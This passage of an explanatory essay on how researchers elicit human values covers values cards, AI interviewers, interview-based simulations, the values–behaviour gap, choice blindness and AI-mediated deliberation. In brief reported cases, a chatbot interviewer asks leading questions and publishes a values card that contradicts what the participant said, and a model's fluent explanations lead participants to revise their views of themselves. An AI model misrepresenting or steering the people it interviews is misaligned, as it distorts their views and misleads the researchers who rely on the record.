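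This is much more specific than a word like "curiosity", and the format can separate values that share a name. Klingefjord and colleagues show three cards that could all be called honesty. One is about doubts over the evidence for a claim, another about how a listener might misunderstand, and the third about bodily sensations that show whether the speaker means what they say. But "Igniting Curiosity" also shows a problem with giving people's values to a chatbot, since one that exchanges only text cannot see anyone's eyes light up.

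### From cards to a ranking

The study recruited 500 Americans, representative of the country by age, sex and political affiliation. Each chose one of three questions someone might ask ChatGPT. The first came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, and the second from the parent of the boy who refused to do his homework. The third asked what weapons rioters used at the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. The chatbot asked participants what ChatGPT should consider in its answer.

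GPT-4 then wrote stories in which a fictional person moves from one value to another. In one, the narrator used to believe in discipline but found it exhausting. After a chat with a friend about astronomy led to hours of happy reading, the narrator concluded that curiosity works better. Participants each read three such stories and said whether the person had become wiser, meaning that the new value clarified what was important about the old one or balanced it with other concerns. The moral graph consists of the value cards, with a link from the old value's card to the new one's wherever a majority agreed that the person had become wiser.

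The researchers ranked the cards with PageRank, the algorithm Google developed to rank web pages. Each card passes part of its score, 85% in PageRank's usual setting, to the cards that people judged wiser. Suppose participants judge card A wiser than both B and C, and D wiser than A. If every card starts with a score of 1, A scores 1 + 0.85 × (1 + 1) = 2.7, and D scores 1 + 0.85 × 2.7, or about 3.3. D ranks first, although A won more comparisons, because D receives most of A's high score.

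Klingefjord and colleagues argue that this lets expertise rise without anyone deciding in advance who the experts are. They found 60 conversations in which participants said they had had or considered an abortion. The most common value in these conversations, "Informed Autonomy", rose to the top of the PageRank results as more people took part, but fell slightly in a count of direct votes. The example is encouraging, but it covers only one value on one question, and that value came from just 22% of the 60 conversations.

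PageRank also gives a lot of weight to individual links. Without the link from A to D in the example, D's score would fall from 3.3 to 1. The finished graph had only 100 links among 85 values. With 500 people reading three stories each, each link can have received at most 15 votes on average.

### What the figures show

The median participant finished in 15 minutes, 97% of participants reached a values card, and 89.1% felt well represented. When participants saw their own value beside one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise, 89% thought their value's position was fair. The method also scored higher on such questions than two comparison exercises in which 300 people each voted on short statements.

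The 97% shows that nearly everyone was willing to keep talking. The chatbot was instructed to ask questions until it could confidently write a card, so a finished card does not show that it found something the person had never expressed. Participants reported leaving with a clearer idea of what mattered to them, which is better evidence but still their own impression.

Feeling represented is not evidence of accuracy either. In 1948 the psychologist Bertram Forer gave all his students the same personality description and told each it was theirs alone. On average, they rated its accuracy at about 4.3 out of 5. Values cards are flattering and fairly general, so some people might well accept a card from someone else's interview.

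Before showing a participant a new card, the software compared it with existing ones. If GPT-4 judged that two cards described the same value, the participant saw the earlier card, which came from another person's conversation. Afterwards, 95% said their merged card represented them well. The model may have merged the cards correctly, or people may accept any card that is roughly right. Researchers could test this by showing participants their own card alongside several others on the same subject and counting how often they pick their own.

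A similar doubt affects the evidence that the values apply widely. Participants approved cards written for their own question 38.2% of the time and cards written for other questions 38.3% of the time, which Klingefjord and colleagues take as a sign that the cards generalise. But if a card about abortion suits a question about homework just as well, it may have lost the detail that made it worth collecting.

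The votes on wisdom, and the ranking built from them, also partly measure how persuasively GPT-4 writes, because it wrote each story to make the change look like progress. It could probably have written an equally moving story about a dreamer who discovers discipline and finally finishes something. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway participants, but they report no test of stories in which the change runs the other way.

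### Feeling understood and being understood

*AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) included some of the checks that the moral graph study lacked. Twenty people in their twenties chatted casually with a chatbot called Day for about a month and completed a 57-question survey of their values. An AI model then used the chats to predict their survey answers and to answer other questions as if it were them.

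Participants rated how much these imitations sounded like them, without knowing how the model had produced them. Answers based on their chats averaged 4.8 to 5.0 out of 6, and answers meant to express the opposite values averaged 2.3 to 3.1, so people can tell a good imitation from a bad one. But answers based on random values still averaged 3.4 to 3.7, sometimes because they were pleasant and general. Part of any high rating probably reflects participants' willingness to agree.

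The model's survey predictions were less impressive. They matched participants' own answers exactly 30% of the time and came within one point on the six-point scale 64% of the time. Random guessing would be exactly right 17% of the time and within one point at most half the time. In a blind comparison, 15 of the 20 participants preferred the profile from their own survey, and five preferred the model's. The survey was an imperfect standard, since some people had misread its questions and one Korean participant said that Koreans tend to choose answers in the middle.

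Many of the errors came from treating a value as unimportant because the person hadn't mentioned it. One man rated the security of his country at 5 out of 6, but the model gave it 2 because he had never mentioned it. Another participant rated caring for nature at 6, and the model again gave it 2. The model also underestimated how much people valued tradition. This is the same reporting bias within a single person's conversations, and an interviewer could have corrected it by asking.

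The man who had rated security at 5 read the model's explanation and began to agree that he didn't think about the subject. Yun, Taranova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras*, report that some participants found the model's reasoning so persuasive that they immediately revised their view of themselves. By the end, 13 of the 20 believed that AI can understand human values. A person's agreement with a description is therefore weak evidence for it once they have read a fluent argument in its favor. It is harder to tell whether such a conversation uncovers a value or creates one, and the same question arises when people discuss their values in groups.

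### The interviewer's words

Klingefjord and colleagues publish one complete conversation, which shows how an interviewer's wording can enter the record. The participant began by saying that abortion was murder. When the chatbot asked for a personal story, the participant recalled once thinking they were pregnant. They said they would have had an abortion because they were in college and more concerned about themselves. They remembered being scared and not thinking through the consequences. The technique worked well, drawing out a frank memory from someone who had started with a slogan, in three questions.

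The questions then became leading. The chatbot asked whether consulting the Bible made the participant feel more confident in their decisions and more aligned with their values. The participant agreed in almost the same words. It would have been better to ask what happened the last time they consulted it.

The resulting card, "Religious Adherence", contains little of the memory. It refers to feelings of "loyalty and blessing", words that neither the participant nor the chatbot had used, and omits the fear that the participant had described. The card may have come from someone else's interview through the merging step, but either way its abstract language is closer to the chatbot's than to the participant's.

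According to the card, ChatGPT should also help users follow their own religious beliefs. The participant objected that it should do this only for Christians, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist would violate the participant's own faith. The chatbot replied that the card applied only to the participant, and when they objected again, it asked only about their own conversations with ChatGPT. They answered "Yes but only with fellow Christians". The chatbot thanked them and ended the interview without changing the card. Many people will prefer the published version, but it misrepresents this participant's values because it includes a tolerance they had explicitly rejected.

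Human interviewers also ask leading questions and tidy up people's answers. But their habits vary, so some of their errors cancel out across a large study. When one model conducts every interview, the same habits affect all of them. Keeping the full transcript and quoting people's own words on the card would at least let others check for these errors.

### Interviews with 80,508 people

The largest use of AI interviewing so far was on a narrower subject, what people want from AI. Over one week in December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to be interviewed by a version of its Claude model. According to Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, 80,508 people in 159 countries took part, in 70 languages. If each interview took 15 minutes, human interviewers would have needed about 20,000 hours, or ten years of full-time work for one person.

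The interviewer asked everyone the same set of questions and adapted its follow-ups to their answers. The questions included what AI would do for them if they could wave a magic wand, whether AI had ever taken a step towards that vision, and what they feared might go wrong.

The interviewer also used a form of laddering, asking what the vision would make possible. Many people who first mentioned productivity then talked about life outside work. A worker in Colombia who wanted to be more efficient described a Tuesday when AI had let them cook with their mother instead of finishing tasks. Claude sorted 18.8% of people under professional excellence and 11.1% under free time. The follow-up question implied there was a deeper hope to find, so it may have encouraged some people to supply one.

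Claude then placed each person's vision in a single main category. This makes 80,508 conversations manageable but hides conflicts between values. Someone torn between a career and time with family, for example, would appear under only one. The original transcripts should preserve such conflicts, but there are too many for one person to read.

The study missed people who do not use Claude, including those who avoid AI because of their values, and users who ignored the invitation. It would probably have missed the resident with the teapot, and it might have missed many of the staff. The large sample makes the percentages very precise for the people who answered, but it does not correct for bias in who answered. The questions were also about AI, so values came up only where they affected what people wanted from it.

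### AI and human interviewers compared

In October 2026, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues published *Can AI interview?*, which they describe as the first direct comparison of data from AI and human interviewers. They randomly assigned university students to an AI or a human interviewer, with the same chat window and question guide for both. The students described a time when they had needed help with their studies and received it, and another when they had needed help but did not ask. The researchers analysed 41 interviews.

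| | AI interviewer | Human interviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Median length | 28.9 minutes | 28.3 minutes |
| Questions answered | 31 | 14 |
| Time to write a question | 3 seconds | 39 seconds |
| Text from each student | 3,244 characters | 1,968 characters |
| Length of each answer | 112 characters | 150 characters |
| Specificity of answers, out of 5 | 3.6 | 3.8 |

The AI interviewer collected 65% more text because it asked more than twice as many questions. The differences in answer length and specificity could be due to chance, but the study had too few students to rule out that human interviewers drew out answers up to 0.7 points more specific. That would matter for tacit values, because a precise memory may reveal more about them than many general answers.

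The comparison also favored the AI in some ways. The human interviewers had some training but were not experts, and they had to type, without tone of voice or facial expressions. The researchers discarded all four AI interviews from the first day because the system repeated questions and, in one case, produced long irrelevant passages. But the AI was a small model that ran on the researchers' own equipment, and current leading models are far more capable. The result suggests that AI can match a lightly trained research assistant in a typed interview, but it provides little evidence of how AI would compare with a skilled interviewer in person.

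A more capable model is not always a better interviewer. When Wuttke and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5 in a pre-test, GPT-5 lost focus and asked too many follow-up questions. They went back to GPT-4o, for which they had already refined their instructions.

Their main study, published in June 2026, randomly assigned 1,039 people in Germany to a voice interview, a text interview or a choice between the two. People who spoke produced about 609 words on average, compared with 300 for those who typed, and took slightly less time. Typed answers became noticeably shorter after about ten exchanges, which is a drawback for laddering because it depends on the later answers.

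Only 571 people remained in the analysis. The researchers could not match about a quarter of the interviews to survey records because participants had to type an identification number. Others dropped out, especially those who had to use voice. Those who finished said the conversation captured their views much better than a standard survey did, but many would still rather take the survey next time. People who had chosen voice strongly preferred the conversation, so offering a choice seems sensible.

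The interviews revealed differences that the survey did not show. Supporters of two German parties, the SPD and the FDP, gave fairly similar answers on average about whether to restrict immigration. But social cohesion accounted for 19% of what SPD supporters said and 9% of what FDP supporters said.

### Cost

The table below has rough estimates of the cost per interview, which none of these studies reports. They are based on paying participants $20 an hour and an interviewer $40 an hour, which matches the ethnographer's salary assumed earlier. They also include an hour for the interviewer to schedule the interview and check the transcript. Klingefjord and colleagues' chatbot processed about 35,000 tokens, or short pieces of text, per person in 15 minutes. Twice as many tokens would cost 70 cents at an assumed $10 per million.

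| Half-hour interview | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Participant's time | $10 | $10 |
| Interviewer's time | $60 | None |
| Computing | None | $0.70 |
| Total | $70 | $10.70 |

On these assumptions, an AI interview costs less than a sixth as much, and almost all of the money goes to the participant. The gap narrows if some interviews are unusable. If a study paid everyone but could use only 55% of the interviews, as in the German study, each usable one would cost about $19. Even then, a year of the ethnographer's salary would pay for more than 4,000 usable AI interviews. For ordinary subjects, quality now limits AI interviews more than cost does.

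### Flattering answers and articulate people

People may be more candid with a machine because it cannot be shocked. In Guven and colleagues' study, five of the 20 students interviewed by an AI skipped a total of 22 questions, while nobody interviewed by a human skipped any. Refusing to answer a machine may feel less rude, and a skipped question is better than an answer made up to be polite. The students may also just have tired of so many questions. None of these experiments tested whether people admit more to an AI, and some may admit less if they know a company will keep the transcript.

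Moral Graph Elicitation has a more basic problem with social desirability bias, because it counts only criteria that people consider part of living well as values. If the care worker waited partly to rest sore feet, the chatbot would discard that motive as instrumental. If they waited because this resident was their favourite, they would probably not mention it, and none of the four strategies would prompt them to. The card would then describe the worker's best motive, which may not have been the strongest one. Interviewers can partly correct for this by asking about occasions when the worker did not wait. Separate evidence is needed to show whether people's accounts match their conduct at all.

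Interviews also seem to favour people who express themselves well. However, Ivey and colleagues found that the clarity of an answer did not predict whether it contributed to a study's findings. Relevance to the research question mattered most, followed by explaining why something was personally significant. But explaining that also takes skill, and their study could not count people who had declined an interview because they found it hard to talk.

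An AI interviewer can help people who have never put a value into words by suggesting some, but then the words, and perhaps the value, are more likely to be the model's. It is safer to let people speak instead of type and to give them time, since someone trying to describe a value for the first time is likely to pause often. Early testers of Wuttke and colleagues' voice system complained that it interrupted while they were still thinking, and the researchers had to adjust it.

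## Do people's accounts of their values match what they do?

Interviews, surveys and values cards record what people say about themselves, so their usefulness depends partly on how well those accounts match what people do. A care worker could sincerely tell an interviewer that residents should pour their own tea, then pour it for most of them that afternoon. One large study used long interviews to predict what more than 1,000 people would say and do next.

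### Predicting people from their interviews

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer speak with 1,052 US adults for about two hours each. The interviewer followed a script from the American Voices Project, a large interview study of American life, and added about 80 follow-up questions of its own. Participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, completed a personality questionnaire, and played five games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

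The researchers gave a language model information about one person at a time and asked it to predict that person's responses. They first used GPT-4o and later repeated the work with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which produced the figures below. The demographic version of this information included only the person's age, gender, race, ideology and party.

| Basis for the prediction | Survey answers matched | Average error in the games |
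|---|---|---|
| Most common answer, or average choice | 59.3% | 0.28 |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 0.27 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.28 |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 0.29 |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 0.29 |
| The person's own responses two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.21 |

The survey column shows how often, across 150 questions, the model picked the exact option the person had picked. People matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time, which is a fairer benchmark than 100%. Giving the model both interviews and surveys closed about two thirds of the gap between its accuracy with demographics and this benchmark.

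The researchers removed survey questions that closely resembled interview questions, but participants still directly stated the answers to about one in ten of the remaining questions during their interviews, and gave the model a basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. For example, a person who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. Much of the benefit remained when the model was given only a random fifth of each transcript, which still produced 67.1% accuracy.

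Richer accounts also made the predictions less generic. Predictions from demographics matched the person's answers 61% of the time, but matched predictions made with no information about the person 75% of the time. Predictions from interviews and surveys matched the person's answers more often (73%) than they matched the no-information predictions (64%). The richer accounts roughly halved several statistical distortions, such as making people's opinions look too uniform or too closely tied to their politics.

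However, a survey also records what people say. Its results show that one account predicts another, which is useful, but not that either matches what people do. The games test that better because participants' choices could cost them money.

### Games for real money

In the dictator game, participants had $5 and decided how much to give to another participant. In the trust game, one player had $3 and could send some of it to another, the researchers tripled the amount sent, and the second player decided how much to return. Participants played both roles, which the researchers counted as two games. In the public goods game, four people had $4 each and could put money into a common pot, which the researchers doubled and divided equally, so each dollar contributed paid 50 cents to every player, including the contributor. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players earned $6 each if both cooperated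 and $4 each if neither did. If only one cooperated, that player earned $2 and the other earned $8.

The researchers put each choice on a scale from 0 to 1. Giving away $2 of the $5 counts as 0.4, so a prediction of $1, or 0.2, would have an error of 0.2. Predictions based on the most detailed accounts had an average error of 0.29, compared with 0.27 for those based on demographics. That difference could be due to chance, and neither was clearly better than predicting the average choice for everyone.

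Choices in the games also seem to depend less on stable differences between people than survey answers do. Using people's later survey answers to predict their earlier ones produced half as many errors as guessing the most common answer. In the games, using their later choices reduced the error by only a quarter compared with guessing the average choice.

The interviews may have brought no improvement because they missed what drives conduct. The script covered people's lives and opinions and was not designed to find out how they would share money with a stranger. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express without showing how those values affect their behavior under different incentives, such as when nobody will learn who was generous.

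The games are also unusual situations, involving a few dollars, an anonymous stranger and no continuing relationship. A care worker who is patient with the same resident every day might keep all $5 in the dictator game without contradicting what they said about tea.

A third possibility is that the model simulated people as too rational. Its simulated participants chose the highest-earning options more often than real participants did, and adding interviews and surveys did not reduce this bias. The interview transcripts may have contained useful information that the model did not use.

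Another experiment casts some doubt on this last explanation. The researchers trained a smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' actual choices so it could learn how people play. Its error in the games was 0.24 with interviews and surveys and 0.25 with demographics alone, so the fuller accounts still added almost nothing. On the survey, the same comparison gave 75.2% and 62.2%. But in the games the trained model predicted the same choice for nearly everyone, so it may not have learned to use the interviews. Asking people to predict the choices from the transcripts would help show whether the transcripts contain the necessary information.

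The safest conclusion is that a general interview about someone's life is a poor guide to small, anonymous decisions about money. It may still be a good guide to decisions the interview covered. The sample also underrepresented people who had not finished high school, who made up 2.3% of it against a target of 10.6%. Three of the researchers later co-founded a company that sells simulations of human behaviour, though they designed the study and collected the data before that.

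### From a general value to a particular act

Values and conduct are weakly linked outside games too. *Why Are General Moral Values Poor Predictors of Concrete Moral Behavior* (van den Berg, Kroesen and Chorus, 2022) reviews studies that compared general moral values with particular kinds of behaviour. The correlations were at most 0.2 to 0.3, so values explained no more than 4% to 9% of the differences in behaviour. The paper's own three studies compared answers to moral questionnaires with everyday conduct such as volunteering and following COVID-19 rules. General values again predicted conduct poorly, while values worded for the particular context did somewhat better. Participants reported their own conduct, so the link with what they actually did may be weaker still.

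Van den Berg and colleagues explain this with a four-stage model of moral decisions. A person has to notice that a value is at stake, judge that it outweighs other concerns, form an intention, and carry it out. If the care worker got through each stage 80% of the time, even a sincere belief in residents' independence would lead to action only 41% of the time (0.8⁴).

A value that barely predicts one act may still predict a pattern of acts quite well. Suppose a value has a correlation of 0.2 with any single act, and the acts have a correlation of 0.1 with one another. Its correlation with the average of 50 acts would be 0.2 × √(50 / (1 + 49 × 0.1)), or about 0.58, because many of the other influences cancel out. One tea round is therefore too little evidence to judge the worker's sincerity, and 50 rounds would be much better.

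### Hypothetical and real dilemmas

People may also misjudge what they would do in a situation they have never faced. In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) told 192 students that a painful electric shock would hit a cage of five mice in 20 seconds unless they pressed a button to send it to a cage with one mouse. No mouse received a shock, but most participants found the situation very uncomfortable. Another 83 students only read a description and said what they would do. Of those who faced the real choice, 16% did not press the button, compared with 34% of those who imagined it.

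In ten imaginary dilemmas, all the students had also rated how appropriate it would be to harm one to save several. These ratings predicted what students said they would do with the mice, but did not reliably predict what students facing the real cages did. The ratings did predict how much doubt and discomfort those students felt, so they seem to have measured something real about the students, even if it did not determine their choice.

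The study is weaker evidence of a gap than its main result suggests. Critics pointed out that the researchers had not shown that the ratings predicted real choices worse than imagined ones, and a direct test found no significant difference. Bostyn and Roets (2019) replied that the study was too small for this test, and called it "far from conclusive". Different people also made the real and imagined choices, so nobody's prediction about the mice could be checked against their own action. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* (2025) adds that a real setting may make people more willing to act, without changing how they reason about right and wrong.

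A later project, *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, used real shocks and human volunteers. Its 794 participants could let two people receive a painful shock or redirect it to a third. This time, answers to hypothetical dilemmas did predict real choices. The paper describes the link as moderate. Bostyn's essay *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality* calls it "only very modest".

Participants then faced the same choice again, and about a third switched, mostly to share the pain more fairly. Their explanations show that many were following a consistent principle, that nobody should suffer twice while others escaped. Someone who saw only their button presses might conclude that they had no settled values.

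Hypothetical answers can also make people look better than their actions do. In *What we say and what we do* (2012), FeldmanHall and colleagues found that people were more willing to harm others for money in a real situation than in an imagined one. An interviewer should therefore be especially cautious when people say they would make a sacrifice they have never had to make.

### Interviews and usage records

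Company records offer another way to check what people say. In *Introducing Anthropic Interviewer* (Anthropic, 2025), an AI interviewed 1,250 professionals about their work. Of them, 65% said AI mainly collaborated with them and 35% said it mainly did tasks for them. Records of how people used Claude showed a more even split, with 47% of tasks involving collaboration and 49% automation.

The comparison cannot show that people exaggerate their own part in the work, because the interviews and the records came from different samples and interviewees may have used other AI products. Anthropic also notes that people may rework Claude's output after the conversation ends. The percentages also measure different things, since one is a share of people and the other a share of tasks. A writer who spends a morning drafting with Claude and then hands it ten small formatting jobs could truthfully call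 the relationship collaborative, although 10 of the 11 tasks would count as automation.

A fair test compares what people say with what the same people do. For example, recordings showed that Raquel played far more backgammon than she had suggested. Sometimes an interview alone reveals the mismatch. All 125 creative professionals whom Anthropic interviewed said they wanted to stay in control of their work, but many also described moments when AI had made the creative decisions. One artist described the split as "60% AI, 40% my ideas".

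### Do people know their own reasons?

An honest account can still be wrong if people don't know why they act. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson made this case in *Telling more than we can know* (1977). In one experiment, people compared four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered. However, because the pairs were identical, participants had no good reason to find for their choice.

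Later experiments tested opinions that we might expect people to know better. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a park to rate moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Some statements were general principles, and others concerned current issues such as government surveillance of email. When participants turned the page, a hidden patch of glue pulled away a slip of paper and exposed reversed versions of some statements. For example, "forbidden" had become "permitted", while the rating stayed the same. The researchers then asked participants to explain three of their ratings, including two that now expressed the opposite of their original view.

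Participants failed to notice about 53% of the reversals, and 69% of participants missed at least one. Many gave coherent arguments for the opposite of what they had said minutes earlier. The researchers counted reversals generously, treating one as noticed even if the person only claimed afterwards to have felt that something was wrong. People who said they held strong moral views in general were no more likely to notice. Those with a stronger opinion about a particular statement noticed more often, but they still missed 31% of reversals when they had chosen 1 or 9, the ends of the scale.

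Researchers call this effect choice blindness. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, note that others have replicated it in various domains, and that people sometimes come to like the option they didn't choose. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* extended the method to politics. This is a serious problem for any method that asks people to confirm a description of themselves, because someone who will defend the opposite of their own rating may well approve a values card that is subtly wrong.

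Choice blindness does not show that people have no values. The ratings people give to abstract statements in a park may never have guided anything they did. Some participants may also have trusted the sheet of paper over their memory, which is usually sensible. A worker who has let the same resident pour her tea for two years would probably be harder to fool about it, although nobody seems to have tested this.

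Newer research has found more accurate self-knowledge. Researchers can have people make many choices between options that differ in features such as price and quality, calculate how much weight each person gave each feature, and then ask them what weights they used. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025), the average correlation between the reported and calculated weights ranged from 0.57 to 0.86 across studies. Between a third and a half of participants also correctly identified the overall method they had used to choose, two to three times the rate expected by chance. Decision scientists had expected people to know much less about their weights.

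People describe their priorities less accurately in some areas, such as choosing a school. *Parental rights or parental wrongs* (2024) found a correlation of only about 0.4 between how important parents said various features of a school were and how much weight those features carried in their choices. But in one of the studies, replacing the calculated weights with the ones parents stated would have changed only 16% of the choices, so an imperfect account of someone's priorities can still predict most of what they choose.

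*Stranger than Fiction* discusses the philosopher Peter Carruthers's view that people work out their own mental states by interpretation, much as they work out other people's. If so, the care worker's explanation of the teapot is one interpretation among several. The care worker usually has far more evidence than a visitor, but their explanation needs checking too.

### When accounts and conduct disagree

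Economists often trust choices over statements, because people have to give something up to make a choice but not to make a statement. But people also act from temptation, from habit, and within limits that others set. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described an unwilling addict, who takes a drug while wishing not to want it. A system that learned the addict's values only from conduct would help them get more of the drug. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that we cannot separate what someone values from how they choose by observing their conduct alone, however much of it we observe.

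A worker may say residents should pour their own tea but keep pouring it for them. Such a mismatch does not show that the stated value is false. The reason for it matters, and researchers can often find that reason by changing the situation.

| Possible reason | Evidence that would support it | What should count for more |
|---|---|---|
| Too little time | The worker waits when a third colleague joins the round | The account |
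| Habit | The worker stops pouring after a colleague points it out | The account |
| Temptation to finish early | The worker regrets it and welcomes a reminder | The account, unless the worker keeps ignoring the reminder |
| A wish to sound good | The worker still pours when there is plenty of time and nobody is watching | Conduct |

Whether to give more weight to what people say or to what they do also depends on what the evidence is for. A manager who needs to know how long the tea round will take should look at past rounds, because what staff do in similar conditions is the best guide to what they will do next. Someone designing a robot to help the staff should give more weight to what they say they are trying to achieve. Otherwise the robot might learn to treat pouring quickly as the goal, when staff rush because there are too few of them.

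People's accounts of their values deserve more trust when they concern a specific recent event, stay the same over several weeks, and include something unflattering. What people do is better evidence of their values when they had a real alternative and gave something up. If a worker regularly stays ten minutes after a shift so that a resident can finish pouring a drink, that is strong evidence that the worker values something about that moment, even if they have never been able to say what. We still need the worker's explanation to tell whether they value the resident's independence or her company.

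## Does group deliberation uncover values or create them?

Deliberation is structured group discussion in which people hear reasons and information before judging. An interviewer can ask the care worker why they leave the teapot with the resident, but will seldom disagree with the answer, whereas a colleague might. Suppose the staff discuss a resident who has spilled hot tea on her wrist, and the colleague who pours every cup says spills like this are the reason. The worker, who has never had to defend waiting for residents to pour their own tea, now has to say why it is worth the risk of a scald, and may talk about how few decisions the resident still makes in a day.

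Disagreement makes people state what they had assumed everyone shared. Using a specific case also helps. Asking the room whether to "respect residents" would reveal nothing, because everyone would agree, but people react to a case like the spilled tea before they have a principle ready, as they did to the picture of people boating at a gurdwara. However, the worker may have made up the answer on the spot because the colleague was waiting for one.

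### STELA

Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024), in *STELA*, used discussions of particular cases to write rules for chatbots. The Google DeepMind team recruited 44 people from four historically marginalised communities in the United States: 12 women, 11 African Americans, 12 Southeast Asians and 9 Latina, Latino or Latinx people. Each community had two online focus groups with different participants.

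The researchers first needed conversations that people would disagree about. Experts on hateful speech listed harmful themes for each community, and a language model then generated conversations in which a user steers a chatbot towards those themes. From hundreds of these, the researchers chose ones that were neither harmless nor blatantly offensive. In one, a software engineer from rural Southeast Asia asks about a PhD scholarship. The chatbot replies that the engineer no longer counts as underprivileged because of five years in industry.

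Before meeting, participants rated six to nine conversations for appropriateness on a seven-point scale and could explain each rating in writing. They then discussed the conversations for 90 minutes with a professional moderator and privately rated each one again.

Two researchers turned the discussions into rules by each going through their own notes for comments on what was wrong with a reply or what would have been better. When a participant said that an answer "came off as judgmental and mean", the draft rule was that a chatbot should not be rude or judgemental towards the user. They kept rules that only one of them had found, merged similar rules from different groups, and asked outside experts to check the wording against what participants had said. This left 38 rules, which the researchers compared with the published rules for Anthropic's Claude, DeepMind's Sparrow and Meta's Llama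 2.

| Share of rules about | STELA | Claude | Sparrow | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impartiality | 21% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Helpfulness | 19% | 5% | 17% | 7% |
| Intellectual humility | 13% | 5% | 4% | 0% |
| Factual accuracy | 11% | 2% | 8% | 7% |
| Avoiding harm | 11% | 30% | 38% | 73% |
| Human rights | 0% | 11% | 0% | 13% |

These are approximate because some rules count towards several categories. The table omits honesty, consideration for the user, formality and deference to human interests. The communities put much more weight on impartiality than the developers did, and less on avoiding harm.

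Participants also gave reasons that a bare rule would leave out. They worried that chatbots dwell on the faults of minority cultures, and one reversed the case by imagining a chatbot that introduced the United States by mentioning its gun violence. Few people would write down that a country's faults do not belong in the first sentence about it, but the reversed example makes the norm obvious. In the scholarship discussion, a participant objected to discouraging someone "right off the bat" when cost might decide whether they studied at all.

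The comparison does not show that discussion produced these differences. The participants had different backgrounds from the developers, responded to examples that researchers had picked, and could write down their reasons before anyone spoke. A second group that only completed the survey would have shown what discussion added. Rules about human rights may be missing simply because the subject never came up in the conversations. Bergman and colleagues also point out that participants did not propose the rules themselves. The researchers did not train a model on the rules, whereas Anthropic has trained one on principles that members of the public wrote.

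### Fishkin's trilemma and the Meta forum

The political scientist James Fishkin argues that three democratic aims conflict. Equality means everyone's voice counts the same, participation means as many people as possible take part, and deliberation means they think the issues through. Elections offer equality and participation but little deliberation. Open online forums offer participation and some deliberation, but organised or persistent people can dominate them. A small representative group that talks for a weekend can have equality and deliberation, but it leaves out almost everyone else.

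Fishkin's own method, deliberative polling, accepts the third compromise. Organisers survey a representative sample, give people balanced information and time to discuss it, then survey them again. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports on a deliberative poll about chatbots that Meta and Stanford University held over a weekend in October 2023. The 1,545 participants, in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, received arguments for and against 38 proposals and discussed them in small video groups. Software managed the speaking queue and prompted people who had not spoken. The groups also agreed on questions to put to panels of experts. A control group of 1,108 people answered both surveys without taking part in the discussions.

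In Brazil, Germany and the United States, opinion moved most on whether chatbots should use someone's past conversations without telling them. Support fell by about one point on a scale from 0 to 10, and the share of Americans opposed rose from 36% to 52%. In Spain, the fourth country, the largest change was a 0.9-point rise in support for stopping chatbots with an entertaining personality from answering questions outside that role.

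Opinions on using AI to help with personal relationships, provided the other person knows, were among the most stable. Average support changed by less than 0.4 points in every country, and by only 0.01 in the United States. Opinions on letting chatbots use people's online activity to personalise conversations also barely changed.

The control group also changed its mind on some questions. In Germany, its support for using past conversations without notice fell by almost half a point, so the extra fall among people who deliberated could be due to chance. Across 36 proposals in four countries, the change in opinion differed clearly from the control group's in 30 of 144 comparisons, compared with about seven expected by chance alone. Most opinions therefore survived a weekend of counterarguments, and Chang and colleagues rightly treat that stability as a finding.

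Participants' opinions may have changed without their values changing, because they also learned facts. In Germany, Spain and the United States, the share who could say what it means for a chatbot to "hallucinate", or make things up, rose by 16 to 21 percentage points. Someone who has always valued privacy may oppose a practice only after learning that it exists. Other participants probably had no opinion to begin with. The share of German participants who answered "don't know" when asked whether chatbots meant for amusement should favour edgy answers over inoffensive ones fell from 19% before the event to 5% afterwards.

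### The Habermas Machine

In a deliberative poll, people have to be available at the same time. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested a system that passes written opinions through an AI mediator instead. They called it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that people who reason together under ideal conditions will reach agreement. It works as follows:

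1. About five people each write a private opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many candidate statements for the group.
3. A second model uses each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the candidates. The system combines the predicted rankings as in a ranked-choice election and shows the group the leading statements.
4. The participants rank these statements themselves, and everyone receives the winner.
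5. Each person privately writes a critique of it. The system then drafts and selects revised statements in the same way.
6. The participants rank the revised statements, then choose between the original winner and the revised one.

One question takes about 15 minutes, and the participants never talk to one another.

Participants preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators had some training and could earn a bonus, but they were not professionals. In other groups, participants preferred the revised statement to the original about two thirds of the time. Discussion also left groups less divided. In one set of groups, the share in which everyone took the same side rose from 23% to 39%. Groups that only read and rated one another's opinions did not converge. But groups converged similarly when a human mediator's statement won, so the benefit probably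 comes from good mediation rather than anything special about AI.

The machine's statements reflected minority opinions as well as the majority's. Minorities made up 29% of the average divided group. Their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones, which were written after people in the minority had criticised the first draft.

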